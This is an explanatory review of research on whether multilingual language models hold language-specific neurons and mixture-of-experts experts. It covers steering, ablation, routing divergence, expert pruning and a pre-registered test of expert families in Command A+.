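Smaller models sometimes switched language without translating the text. With its German neurons held at their values for German text, BLOOM wrote German in 56% of its outputs, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3. XGLM wrote German in 38% of its outputs and scored zero, often producing only the word "Deutsch".

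An explicit instruction to use another language usually overrides the neurons. When LLaMA-2 7B was told to produce Japanese, turning on its German neurons produced German only 2% of the time, but turning on its Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese and Japanese share characters, and the two languages' neuron sets overlapped more than most in this model.

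### Effects on knowledge and reasoning

Rahmanisa and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice tests while amplifying either the neurons of the test's own language or those of another. Averaging their results over the six models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Own language's neurons | Another language's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (regional knowledge) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
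| XWinograd (commonsense reasoning) | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| XCOPA (commonsense reasoning) | −0.1 | −3.3 |

A few languages gained up to 10 points in some models, but the average benefit was close to zero. The harm from another language's neurons was larger and more consistent on the two reasoning tests. Related pairs, such as Indonesian and Malay, were occasional exceptions on the knowledge test.

The clearest negative result comes from Mondal and colleagues. They wanted to know whether language-specific neurons could help a model apply what it had learned from English examples to languages in which it performs less well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on each task in English, then tested them in other languages while holding the test language's neurons at their average, or at the 90th percentile of their activations. The table gives accuracy on XNLI and exact matches on XQuAD,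 both in percent, for neurons chosen by LAPE:

| Task and language | Llama, no change | Llama, average | Llama, 90th percentile | Mistral, no change | Mistral, average | Mistral, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
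| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 39 | 42 | 40 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 35 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 47 | 24 | 0 |

The gains never exceed three points, while some of the losses are severe. The Chinese results probably exaggerate the damage to comprehension. With the neurons set to their average, Mistral's exact matches fell by half, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. The model seems to have found much the same answers but no longer copied them exactly.

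Choosing neurons by a different rule did not produce consistent gains either, although it raised Llama's exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 61%.

Mondal and colleagues also tried training the neurons. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and restricted its changes in the feed-forward blocks to the neurons of English, the test language or both. Llama's XNLI accuracy stayed within half a point of the original in all three languages. Training random neurons gave almost identical scores of 80.1% in Vietnamese, 74.8% in Hindi and 69.8% in Urdu.

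This is weaker evidence than the result for editing activations. The training examples were all in English, so the Vietnamese neurons were not trained on any Vietnamese text in these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained their selected neurons on text in the language itself, scores rose modestly. The attention blocks were also updated in every run, and may have learned most of what the task required.

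Mondal and colleagues attribute the losses to these neurons being polysemantic, meaning that each serves several functions. A neuron that responds to Hindi may also help the model compare two sentences, so overwriting it would destroy information that the task needs. The losses fit this explanation, but the experiments do not test it directly. Holding a neuron at a constant value would impair it even if it had only one function. There may also have been little to gain, since a model reading a Hindi question already has plenty of evidence that the text is in Hindi.

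*Language Arithmetics* reports more encouraging results on XNLI, XQuAD, Belebele and translation. Adding activation to one language's neurons was neutral or beneficial for most language pairs, with gains of up to 10–20%. Gains were more consistent for translation and question answering than for XNLI and Belebele, and usually larger when the neurons belonged to the test language or a related one. The researchers attribute the difference from Mondal and colleagues' results to testing a wider range of languages, adding to activations instead of replacing them, and using models with no prior training on the tasks.

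The last of these reasons may explain much of the contrast on XNLI. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9% in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three labels. After training on English examples, Mondal and colleagues' version scored 75.0% and 70.0%. A score of 13% suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a valid answer. An intervention that got it to pick one of the labels would raise the score without improving its Urdu. This would also explain why Hindi and Urdu gained from nearly every language's neurons, including those of unrelated languages.

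Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steered learned features instead of single neurons, and report in *Neural FOXP2* that this improved LLaMA-3 8B on several tasks in Hindi and Spanish.

### Choosing a language and being competent in it

These experiments separate two abilities that a fluent answer combines. A model has to select a language, and it has to be able to express and work out something in that language. *CLaS-Bench* scores the two separately. One program identifies the language of an answer, and a second language model judges whether the answer is relevant and coherent, whatever its language. In Aya-Expanse-8B, turning up LAPE neurons gave these results, shown beside those for an English instruction naming the target language:

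| Target language | In target language, neurons | Relevance, neurons | In target language, instruction | Relevance, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 99.6% | 94.9% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Thai | 100.0% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 73.3% |
| Swahili | 99.5% | 14.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |

Steering the neurons switched the model to Swahili as reliably as to Arabic, but the Swahili answers were mostly useless. This is partly because the model's Swahili is poor. Even when it was simply told to answer in Swahili, its answers scored only 48% for relevance. Steering made the answers worse, perhaps because it pushed the model towards Swahili words at every step, whether or not they fitted.

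Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a set of neurons is a language module. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares neurons chosen by LAPE with neurons chosen by its own method. The researchers suppressed the source language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and turned up the target's. Steering with either set produced the target language in 99.8% of cases on average, although the set chosen by the paper's own method had been about 12 times as selective under ablation.

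Steering with the newer method's Chinese neurons succeeded 99% of the time, even though ablating the few neurons it assigns to Chinese alone had hardly any effect. A set of neurons can evidently help switch a language on without being necessary for that language. The same caution applies to steering a mixture-of-experts model through its router.

Language-specific neurons must contribute something to the wording of a text as well as selecting its language, because in most languages ablating them does damage even when the preceding words make the language clear. But reading accuracy mostly survives their removal, and amplifying them adds little, so the ability to reason about a Vietnamese or Arabic text probably lies largely in parts of the network that other languages also use.

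## Do mixture-of-experts models send each language to its own experts?

Mixture-of-experts models only partly separate languages by expert. In most models studied, a token's language strongly affects which experts process it in the last layers, and often in the first, but has much less effect in the middle layers. An expert classified as specific to one language may also process tokens from several others.

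### Measuring where tokens go

A router explicitly selects experts for every token, so researchers can count its selections. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which compares Hebrew with English, records the two usual measures. The first is the share of a language's tokens for which the router selects a given expert. The second is the average probability the router gives that expert, whether or not it selects the expert. The second measure also reflects experts the router almost selected, so it is smoother but less informative about which experts run.

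Suppose a layer has four experts and each token uses one. These invented figures show where the tokens of three languages go:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Slovak | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| English | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

The usual way to compare two rows is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

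Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two languages' shares for expert i, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 if the languages have no expert in common. For Czech and English, the averages are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. Experts 2 and 3 contribute nothing, and each sum is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.37, so the divergence is also 0.37. For Czech and Slovak it is only 0.015.

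The divergence depends only on each expert's total share, so if Expert 2 handled punctuation in Czech and verb endings in English, its 10% share in both languages would still count as agreement. Tokenization can also create a difference, because a router may treat word fragments differently from whole words.

### Apart at the ends, closer in the middle

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing in four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. The researchers ran the same sentences through each model in English and 12 other languages, averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence, and computed the divergence between the averages for each non-English sentence and its English version. Routers concentrate probability on fewer experts in later layers, which affects the divergence, so the researchers corrected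 for this.

Divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle, much like the distribution of language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE departed from it in the first layer, where it used the same few experts for every language. In GPT-OSS, divergence was higher in the first layers than in the last.

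Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, counted shared experts directly. For each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took the experts each language used most and divided the number it shared with English by the number on either list:

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
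| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

For Japanese and Russian, the early layers hardly differ from the middle ones, and only the late layers stand apart.

Zheng and colleagues also listed each language's 30 most used experts across the whole model, and found almost no overlap between languages with a lot of training data and those with little. They call this "routing isolation". But English and Chinese, the two languages with the most data, also shared almost none of their top 30. Each list covers only about half a percent of the model's 6,144 experts, so two languages could have entirely different lists and still share many of the experts they use slightly less often.

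In their middle layers, models tend to route a language more like English the better they understand it. Bandarkar and colleagues measured understanding with Belebele, the reading test, whose passages come from the same source as their sentences. The correlation between a language's score and its divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS's. Bambara, on which the models scored close to guessing, stayed far from English at every depth. These correlations don't show that similar routing causes good performance, since plenty of training data could produce both. Relatedness between languages explained only a small part of the pattern.

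### Experts for text that is not English

To find specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted one share from another:

Δ = share of tokens sent to the expert in the text of interest − share in general English text

An expert that processes 45% of Bengali tokens and 10% of English ones has a Δ of 0.35, so it counts as a multilingual expert at a threshold of 0.3. The same formula identifies maths and medicine experts when the text of interest is English text on those subjects. At that threshold, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and specialised in maths or medicine. The researchers interpret this as a separation between language and the skills a task requires.

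However, the lack of overlap is less striking because the sets are small. In GPT-OSS, only 9 of the roughly 500 experts in the middle layers counted as maths experts. Multilingual experts are also concentrated in the early and late layers, so we would expect little overlap even if the two kinds of specialisation were unrelated.

The finding also pools all languages other than English. An expert counts as multilingual whether it passes the threshold for only Bengali or for all twelve languages. The result therefore separates non-English text from English maths, but doesn't show whether Arabic and Spanish use different experts. In one of the four models, they may largely share them. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, compared languages with one another in the original OLMoE and found that,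 in the last layer, English routing was very different from that of every other language, but the others hardly differed among themselves.

Bandarkar and colleagues then tested whether other languages would benefit from using the experts that English uses for a task. In the middle layers, they raised the router's scores for the maths or medicine experts, by half a standard deviation in most cases. In the other cases they forced the router to select them for every token. These are the average scores over languages other than English, in percent:

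| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

The average gains range from 0.7 to 2.6 points. Results for individual languages varied more. The Swahili maths score rose by 9.6 points in GPT-OSS, while the Thai maths score fell by 4.4 in Qwen3. English scores usually fell slightly. The researchers tuned the threshold and strength of the intervention for each model, which may account for some of the improvement. But the choice of layers mattered more than these settings, and extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers made scores worse. This is reasonable evidence that the experts in the middle layers are useful across languages, though it doesn't establish that any expert is needed for a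 particular language.

### Masking a language's "exclusive" experts

Chen and colleagues tested whether experts were necessary in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they listed the 15 experts that each of ten languages used most. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language contributed more than 40% of the sum of the expert's usage rates across the ten languages. For example, if the router sends an expert 30% of Swahili tokens and 4% of the tokens in each of the other nine languages, Swahili contributes 30 ÷ 66, or 45%, so the expert is exclusive to Swahili. An expert can also be exclusive to two languages: if it receives 30% of Swahili tokens, 30% of Bengali tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of the other eight languages, Swahili and Bengali each contribute 44%.

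The researchers masked these experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, letting the router choose substitutes. They then gave the model MGSM, the school mathematics problems. This table shows accuracy, in percent, with a language's own exclusive experts masked:

| Language | No masking | Early layers | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 |
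| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 |

Masking experts in the early layers almost eliminated the model's ability to solve problems in Swahili and seriously reduced it in Bengali, but barely changed it in Spanish and French. With these experts masked, the model often misread the conditions of a problem, which suggests that it had trouble understanding the question. Masking experts in the middle layers had little effect on performance in any language except Swahili.

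Chen and colleagues conclude that masking one language's experts has little effect on the others. That is true on average, but not for Swahili and Bengali. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when the early experts of one language are masked and the model is tested in another:

| Experts masked | Bengali | Swahili | Spanish | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | −31.2 | −20.4 | +1.2 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
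| Swahili | −12.0 | −48.0 | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| Spanish | −0.4 | −6.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| French | +2.0 | −3.6 | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Chinese | −0.4 | −7.2 | −2.0 | +0.8 | −5.6 |

Masking the Bengali experts lowered accuracy in the other seven languages tested by an average of 2.7 points, but nearly all of that drop was in Swahili. Swahili and Bengali both lost 37% of their original scores, so the Bengali experts fail the one-third rule. The Swahili experts pass, because masking them lowered Bengali's score by a quarter as many points as Swahili's.

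Bengali and Swahili are unrelated and use different scripts, but both have little training data, so some of these experts may serve poorly represented languages in general. Swahili's score fell when the researchers masked any language's early experts, and the drop was 2.4 to 7.2 points for the six languages other than Bengali and Swahili. The main results don't include a baseline with random experts masked, so some of this drop may come from masking experts at all, regardless of which ones.

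Masking the late layers affected the language of the answers more than their correctness. With the late French experts masked, the share of MGSM answers in French fell from 88% to 4%, while accuracy hardly changed. The model still solved the problems but mixed languages in its answers. The same thing happened in a test in which the model had to write in a specified language:

| Late experts masked | Target language, before | Target language, after | Largest drop in another language |
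|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90.8% | 13.1% | 1.4 points (Spanish) |
| German | 95.7% | 21.3% | 0.8 points (French) |
| Bengali | 99.6% | 46.4% | 3.2 points (Swahili) |
| Japanese | 99.6% | 73.7% | 2.0 points (Chinese) |
| Spanish | 93.6% | 85.6% | 1.1 points (French) |

On this measure, all five sets pass the one-third rule easily. They are good candidates for modules that keep the model writing in a particular language, a much narrower role than supporting everything the model can do in that language. For Swahili, by contrast, masking the late experts reduced the share of answers in Swahili only from 91% to 86%, but accuracy dropped sharply, to 20.4% in one of the paper's tables and 30.4% in another.

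### Why well-resourced languages share experts

Qwen3 handles German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic well, but these well-resourced languages have few exclusive experts as a group. Bengali, Swahili, English and Chinese have many more. The paper's main text reports the most for English and Chinese, while its appendix reports the most for Bengali and Swahili, but both report the fewest for the other six. The masking results for Spanish and French are therefore less surprising, since the researchers removed fewer experts for those languages.

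Chen and colleagues suggest that models perform well in well-resourced languages because they can reuse the capacity they developed for English and Chinese. This is plausible because a router chooses experts using only a token's vector. If a Spanish word and its English translation have similar vectors by the middle layers, the router will tend to send them to the same experts. Training on a lot of Spanish text helps the model learn to give them similar vectors. With little Swahili text, Swahili vectors may stay further from the English ones, so the router would send Swahili tokens to experts that learned less from English.

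Load balancing probably contributes too. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that it forces the model to spread the abundant English text over many experts. Text in a language that makes up a tiny fraction of the training data can go to a few experts without upsetting the balance. Routing measurements fit this explanation, with English and Chinese tokens spread over the most experts and Bengali and Swahili tokens over the fewest. Tokens within a non-English sentence are also more likely to share experts than tokens within an English one, especially in the last layers.

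Some of the pattern may come from the choice of languages. If German, Spanish and French use an expert equally, each accounts for at most a third of the expert's use, so the expert is not exclusive to any of them. Bengali has no close relative among the ten languages, so an expert for Indic languages in general would look like an expert for Bengali.

Routing can also depend on chance. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small model on English and German. When they mixed the two languages from the start, the routing specialised mainly in one of them, and which one depended on the random seed. Introducing the languages in stages gave a more balanced result.

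If sharing helps, steering a poorly represented language towards shared experts should improve the model's performance in that language. Chen and colleagues tried this in the middle layers, raising the scores of shared experts in proportion to how strongly English uses them. Average accuracy over six languages on another set of mathematics problems rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, and accuracy in Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. Most of the other gains were one or two questions, and the figures are for the steering strength that worked best.

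### Training a model on more languages

Khandelwal and colleagues continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens, divided evenly between English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. They expected this balanced mixture to make routing differ more between languages. Tokens in the six new languages spread over more experts, but the divergence in routing between languages increased mainly in the final layers. It stayed about the same in the middle layers and fell slightly in the first. The extra training therefore did not produce separate groups of experts throughout the network.

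In the last layer, languages that shared the most tokens in the model's vocabulary tended to use the same experts. The rank correlation between vocabulary overlap and routing divergence was −0.56, stronger than for any other measure of similarity the researchers tried, including language family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had very similar routing. English and Dutch are closely related but share only about 9%, and their routing differed.

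The researchers then used routing to choose which experts to train when adding a related language, such as Slovak after Czech. For each expert in the last two layers, they calculated the gap in usage between the two languages that used it most. If an expert processed 12% of Czech tokens and 8% of Russian ones, the gap would be 4 percentage points in favour of Czech. An expert qualified if its gap was above 1 point, so these experts are far from exclusive to one language.

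MultiBLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Average accuracy over six added languages was as follows:

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9% |
| Random experts | 73.8% |
| Experts of the related language, about 5–7 per layer | 78.7% |
| The same ranking, extended to 20 per layer | 77.7% |
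| Experts of the related language plus five shared ones per layer | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Training experts chosen by language worked clearly better than training randomly chosen ones, but it scored less than two points above no further training. Also training five shared experts per layer brought a much larger improvement. These experts may have helped because they are shared, or because they process more tokens than the experts further down the language ranking, so training them changes more of the model's output.

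Zheng and colleagues obtained similarly mixed results when they trained 128 experts in Qwen3 on Bengali. Training experts chosen through routing raised the score on a question-answering test from 51.5 to 54.2. Training 128 random experts raised it to 53.5, so most of the gain did not depend on which experts were trained.

### Removing everything but the translation experts

In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) came closer to testing whether a subset of experts is sufficient. They kept the experts that GPT-OSS-20B used most while translating and deleted the rest. They ranked experts by routing mass, which is the average weight the router gives an expert's output, counted as zero whenever the router does not select that expert. They also kept more experts in the layers where routing differed most between languages.

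The table shows translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five languages. The researchers chose the experts using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, and the test languages included three others, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin.

| Experts removed | Further training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.926 | 0.958 |
| 50% | None | 0.909 | 0.951 |
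| 69% | None | 0.819 | 0.899 |
| 75% | 10,000 examples | 0.869 | 0.936 |
| 87.5% | 10,000 examples | 0.812 | 0.930 |

With only half of its experts, the model translated almost as well as it did with all of them, even for three languages not used to choose which experts to keep. Russian, one of the three, would probably have suffered if each language depended mostly on its own experts. Translation into other languages was easier to damage than translation into English, which fits the masking results in the last layers.

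When the researchers kept a quarter of the experts, chosen separately for each language, two languages had about three quarters of their experts in common (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6). Random selections would share about a quarter. Some of the shared experts probably handle English or the task itself, because every translation involved English and the routing figures covered the instructions and the source text as well as the translation. The reduced model also kept all its attention blocks, so the remaining experts are sufficient only in combination with them.

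### More experts, more languages

Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it worse at the ones it already covers. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding experts reduces this decline. They trained 64 small models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Each model had 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts per layer and used one expert per token. They then compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, measuring loss on the same 12 languages after equal amounts of training text in each of the 12.

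| Experts per layer | Rise in loss from covering 200 languages instead of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than with a single feed-forward block. Repeating the comparison with other random seeds in a model with about 190 million active parameters gave reductions of 66% to 84%.

Dag and colleagues tested whether extra experts help by letting the model separate its languages. They calculated the mutual information between language and expert, which measures how well a token's language predicts where the router will send it. Moving from 12 to 200 languages raised this value at one of four model sizes and lowered it at the other three. The additional benefit of 32 experts over 16 when covering 200 languages was similar for all three seeds, but the corresponding change in mutual information was positive for one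 and negative for two. With more experts, adding languages hurt performance less, but routing did not consistently depend more on language. The experts also increased the total number of parameters, which could help even if every language used all the experts equally.

### Frequency is not dependence

Engmann and colleagues argue that frequent use of an expert does not show that the model needs it. They tested how well routing statistics, such as how often the model uses an expert overall, predict the expert's importance in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they ranked the experts active on that token by one statistic. They removed the output of the highest-ranked expert, then that of the lowest-ranked one instead, and compared the rise in loss. Across 60 such comparisons in the three models, none of the four statistics they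 tested reliably predicted which expert mattered more.

The test used only English text and removed one expert at one position, so it does not rule out that a language needs a group of experts. The experts are also highly redundant. In the layers tested in the first two thirds of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.09 nats on average. Any ranking would have difficulty predicting such small effects.

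Martin and colleagues, by contrast, found that deleting the most used experts did more harm than deleting random ones. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Suppose expert A processes 40% of Arabic tokens and removing it adds 0.01 nats to the loss on each, while expert B processes 2% and removing it adds 0.5 nats. Averaged over all Arabic tokens, removing A adds 0.004 nats and removing B adds 0.01, so the rarely used expert matters more. If the damage per processed token were the same for both, removing A would do 20 times as much harm because A runs 20 times as often. Deleting heavily used experts can therefore do a lot of damage even if usage is unrelated to how much an expert contributes each time it runs.

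*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain experts", which activate mainly for one subject, from "driver experts", whose routing weights have a large effect on the output when researchers change them.

Salomone and colleagues used routing frequency to choose the expert families in Command A+, then tested them by ablation.

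## Which expert families in Command A+ passed a pre-registered test?

Salomone and colleagues tested six expert families in Command A+, and the Arabic, Spanish and maths families passed the pre-registered test. Only Arabic also passed a stricter test that allows for sampling error. The Chinese, code and general families failed both. Some results were very close, with Spanish passing the first test by 0.002 nats and code failing it by 0.009.

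### Choosing the families in advance

Cohere (2026) released Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model, in May 2026. Its 32 layers hold up to 4,096 experts, at 128 per layer, not counting shared experts. With so many experts, a researcher who tries enough groupings and tests will eventually find a group that looks like a module only by chance.

In pre-registration, researchers write down their hypotheses and pass marks before they see the results, so they can't adjust them to fit. Salomone and colleagues first ran labelled texts through the model and recorded how much weight the router gave each expert on each kind of text. For each of six categories (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, maths, code and general questions), they listed the 16 experts with the highest "lift", and fixed these lists before switching anything off.

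The paper gives no formula for lift, but the word normally means an expert's share of the routing weight on one kind of text divided by its average share. An expert that receives 3% of the routing weight on Arabic text and 1% on average has a lift of 3, as does one that receives 0.3% and 0.1%. The experts in a family are therefore used more on their kind of text than on text in general, but they don't necessarily process most of it.

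The researchers also fixed the one-third ratio and the method for building the random baseline before they saw any results for the families. They name no outside registry, so readers have to rely on their account of the order of events. They describe only the simpler of their two rules as pre-registered. Adding the stricter rule can't have produced the Arabic result, because it makes the test harder to pass. The addition matters more for the paper's negative conclusion, that modularity "mostly dissolves", because most families will fail if researchers add enough requirements.

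### Masking 16 experts

Salomone and colleagues masked each family at every MoE layer, so the router picked eight of the remaining 112 experts, and the model rescaled their weights. In a check, uses of the masked experts fell from thousands to zero. They write that a softmax turns the scores into weights, while Cohere Labs describes a normalised sigmoid. The same experts drop out either way, because masking sets their scores to minus infinity, which both functions turn into a weight of zero.

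The researchers compared each family with about ten random sets of 16 experts. If a router used all its experts equally, a random set would contain, on average, one of the eight experts that process a token in each layer. For Arabic, the random baseline is a loss increase of 0.64 nats from switching off such a set, enough to nearly double perplexity. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports that switching off random experts had a non-negligible effect on whether two other models could answer factual questions.

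The threshold of two standard deviations above the average of the random draws is uncertain because there were only ten draws. If random effects follow a normal distribution, another random set would exceed it about 4% of the time. The threshold is adequate for the large effects in this study but less so for small ones.

For languages, the researchers measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia articles and on passages from FLORES-200, a translation test set. They based the main verdict on the Wikipedia articles. For maths, code and general questions, they measured how often the model answered correctly, how well it predicted a problem's text and how well it predicted the correct solution. The main results use 80 to 150 items per category.

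### Applying the two rules

The table gives the rise in loss, in nats per token. The baseline is the two-standard-deviation threshold, and the ratio is the largest rise elsewhere divided by the rise on the family's own texts.

| Family masked | Rise on its own texts (95% interval) | Random baseline | Largest rise elsewhere | Ratio | Pre-registered rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
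| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | Fail | Fail |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | not given | Fail | Fail |

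To pass the pre-registered test, a family must beat the random baseline and stay within the one-third limit on damage elsewhere. Five of the six families beat the baseline, so the model depends on them to some extent. The general family did not beat it, because masking that family hurt performance on general questions no more than masking random experts did.

Masking the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic text about sixfold, from 8.2 to 49, or by 1.80 nats. A third of that is 0.60, well above the 0.43 nats for English, though 0.43 nats still raises perplexity on English by about half. Spanish is almost exactly at the one-third threshold, because a third of 1.29 is 0.43, and Chinese is far from it.

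The stricter rule accounts for sampling error by applying both conditions to bootstrap intervals. The researchers repeatedly resampled their test items with replacement and recalculated the effects, which gave a 95% interval for each one. A family passes only if the lower end of the interval for its own texts exceeds the random baseline and a third of that lower end exceeds the upper end of the interval for the worst effect elsewhere.

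| Family | A third of the measured rise | A third of its lower end | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Maths | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the measured values, but the rule uses the upper ends of their intervals. Spanish, Chinese and code would fail even if the rule used the measured values. Maths fails because the upper end of the interval for its effect on general questions is at least 0.11. Arabic passes because the upper end of the interval for its effect on English is below 0.58.

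The Chinese and maths families fail the stricter rule for different reasons. The Chinese family is clearly not selective by this measure. The maths family has the lowest ratio of all and fails only because the estimates are too imprecise, so more test questions might well have let it pass.

The result also depends on the one-third threshold. The simple rule would pass no families at a threshold of a tenth, Arabic and maths at a quarter, and Arabic, Spanish, maths and code at two fifths.

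### Spanish and the choice of corpus

The Spanish family was selective on the FLORES-200 passages but borderline on Wikipedia, where masking it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats. One possible reason is that FLORES-200 contains translations of the same passages, while Wikipedia articles differ in subject from one language to another, so differences between languages on Wikipedia may partly reflect subject matter.

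In their discussion, Salomone and colleagues instead suggest that Spanish fails because it shares experts with Arabic. But the two families, with 16 experts each, share only numbers 30 and 86. Two random sets of 16 out of 128 would also share two on average (16 × 16 ÷ 128 = 2). In their results section, the researchers more cautiously say that the study did not isolate the cause. Masking only the other 14 Spanish experts would be a simple test of the explanation.

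Spanish is also far from a complete failure, because the Spanish and Arabic experts clearly do different things. On Arabic text, masking the Arabic experts raised the loss by 1.80 nats, and masking the Spanish ones raised it by 0.43. On Spanish text, masking the Spanish experts raised the loss by 1.29 nats, and masking the Arabic ones raised it by at most 0.43.

### Maths, code and the choice of metric

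The maths family looks selective when the researchers measure how well the model predicts correct solutions, at least before they allow for sampling error, but not when they count correct answers. Masking the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, so the off-target drop was about 70% as large as the drop in maths.

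The researchers suggest that answering an MMLU-Pro question takes reasoning that maths also uses, while predicting a short answer involves little of it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they used only 25 of the MATH-500 problems. A drop of 16 points is four questions, and the standard error of a score on 25 questions can be as high as 10 points.

Results for code also depend on the metric. Masking the code family made no difference to accuracy on 60 short programming problems from HumanEval. But it raised the loss by 1.29 nats on the text of coding problems and by 0.62 nats, nearly half as much, on the text of maths problems. The code experts clearly help the model predict code and mathematical text, but the accuracy test is too small to show whether the model can solve programming problems equally well without them.

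### Taking the baseline into account

The pre-registered rule uses the random baseline to decide whether a family matters, but not when comparing on-target with off-target damage. This is a serious weakness, because random masking harms some languages more than others. The Spanish family's effect on Arabic (0.43 nats) is below the Arabic baseline (0.64), so masking a random set of experts might have hurt Arabic just as much. The maths family's effect on general questions (0.08) is also below the general baseline (0.19).

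Armstrong and colleagues subtract the random effect, but one can't do this exactly from the published table because it combines the effect's average with its spread. Suppose, for example, that random masking raises the loss by an average of 0.40 nats on both Arabic and Spanish. The Spanish family's own effects would then be 0.89 nats on Spanish and 0.03 on Arabic. Its effect on Arabic would no longer be a reason to fail it, though its effect on English or Chinese still might be.

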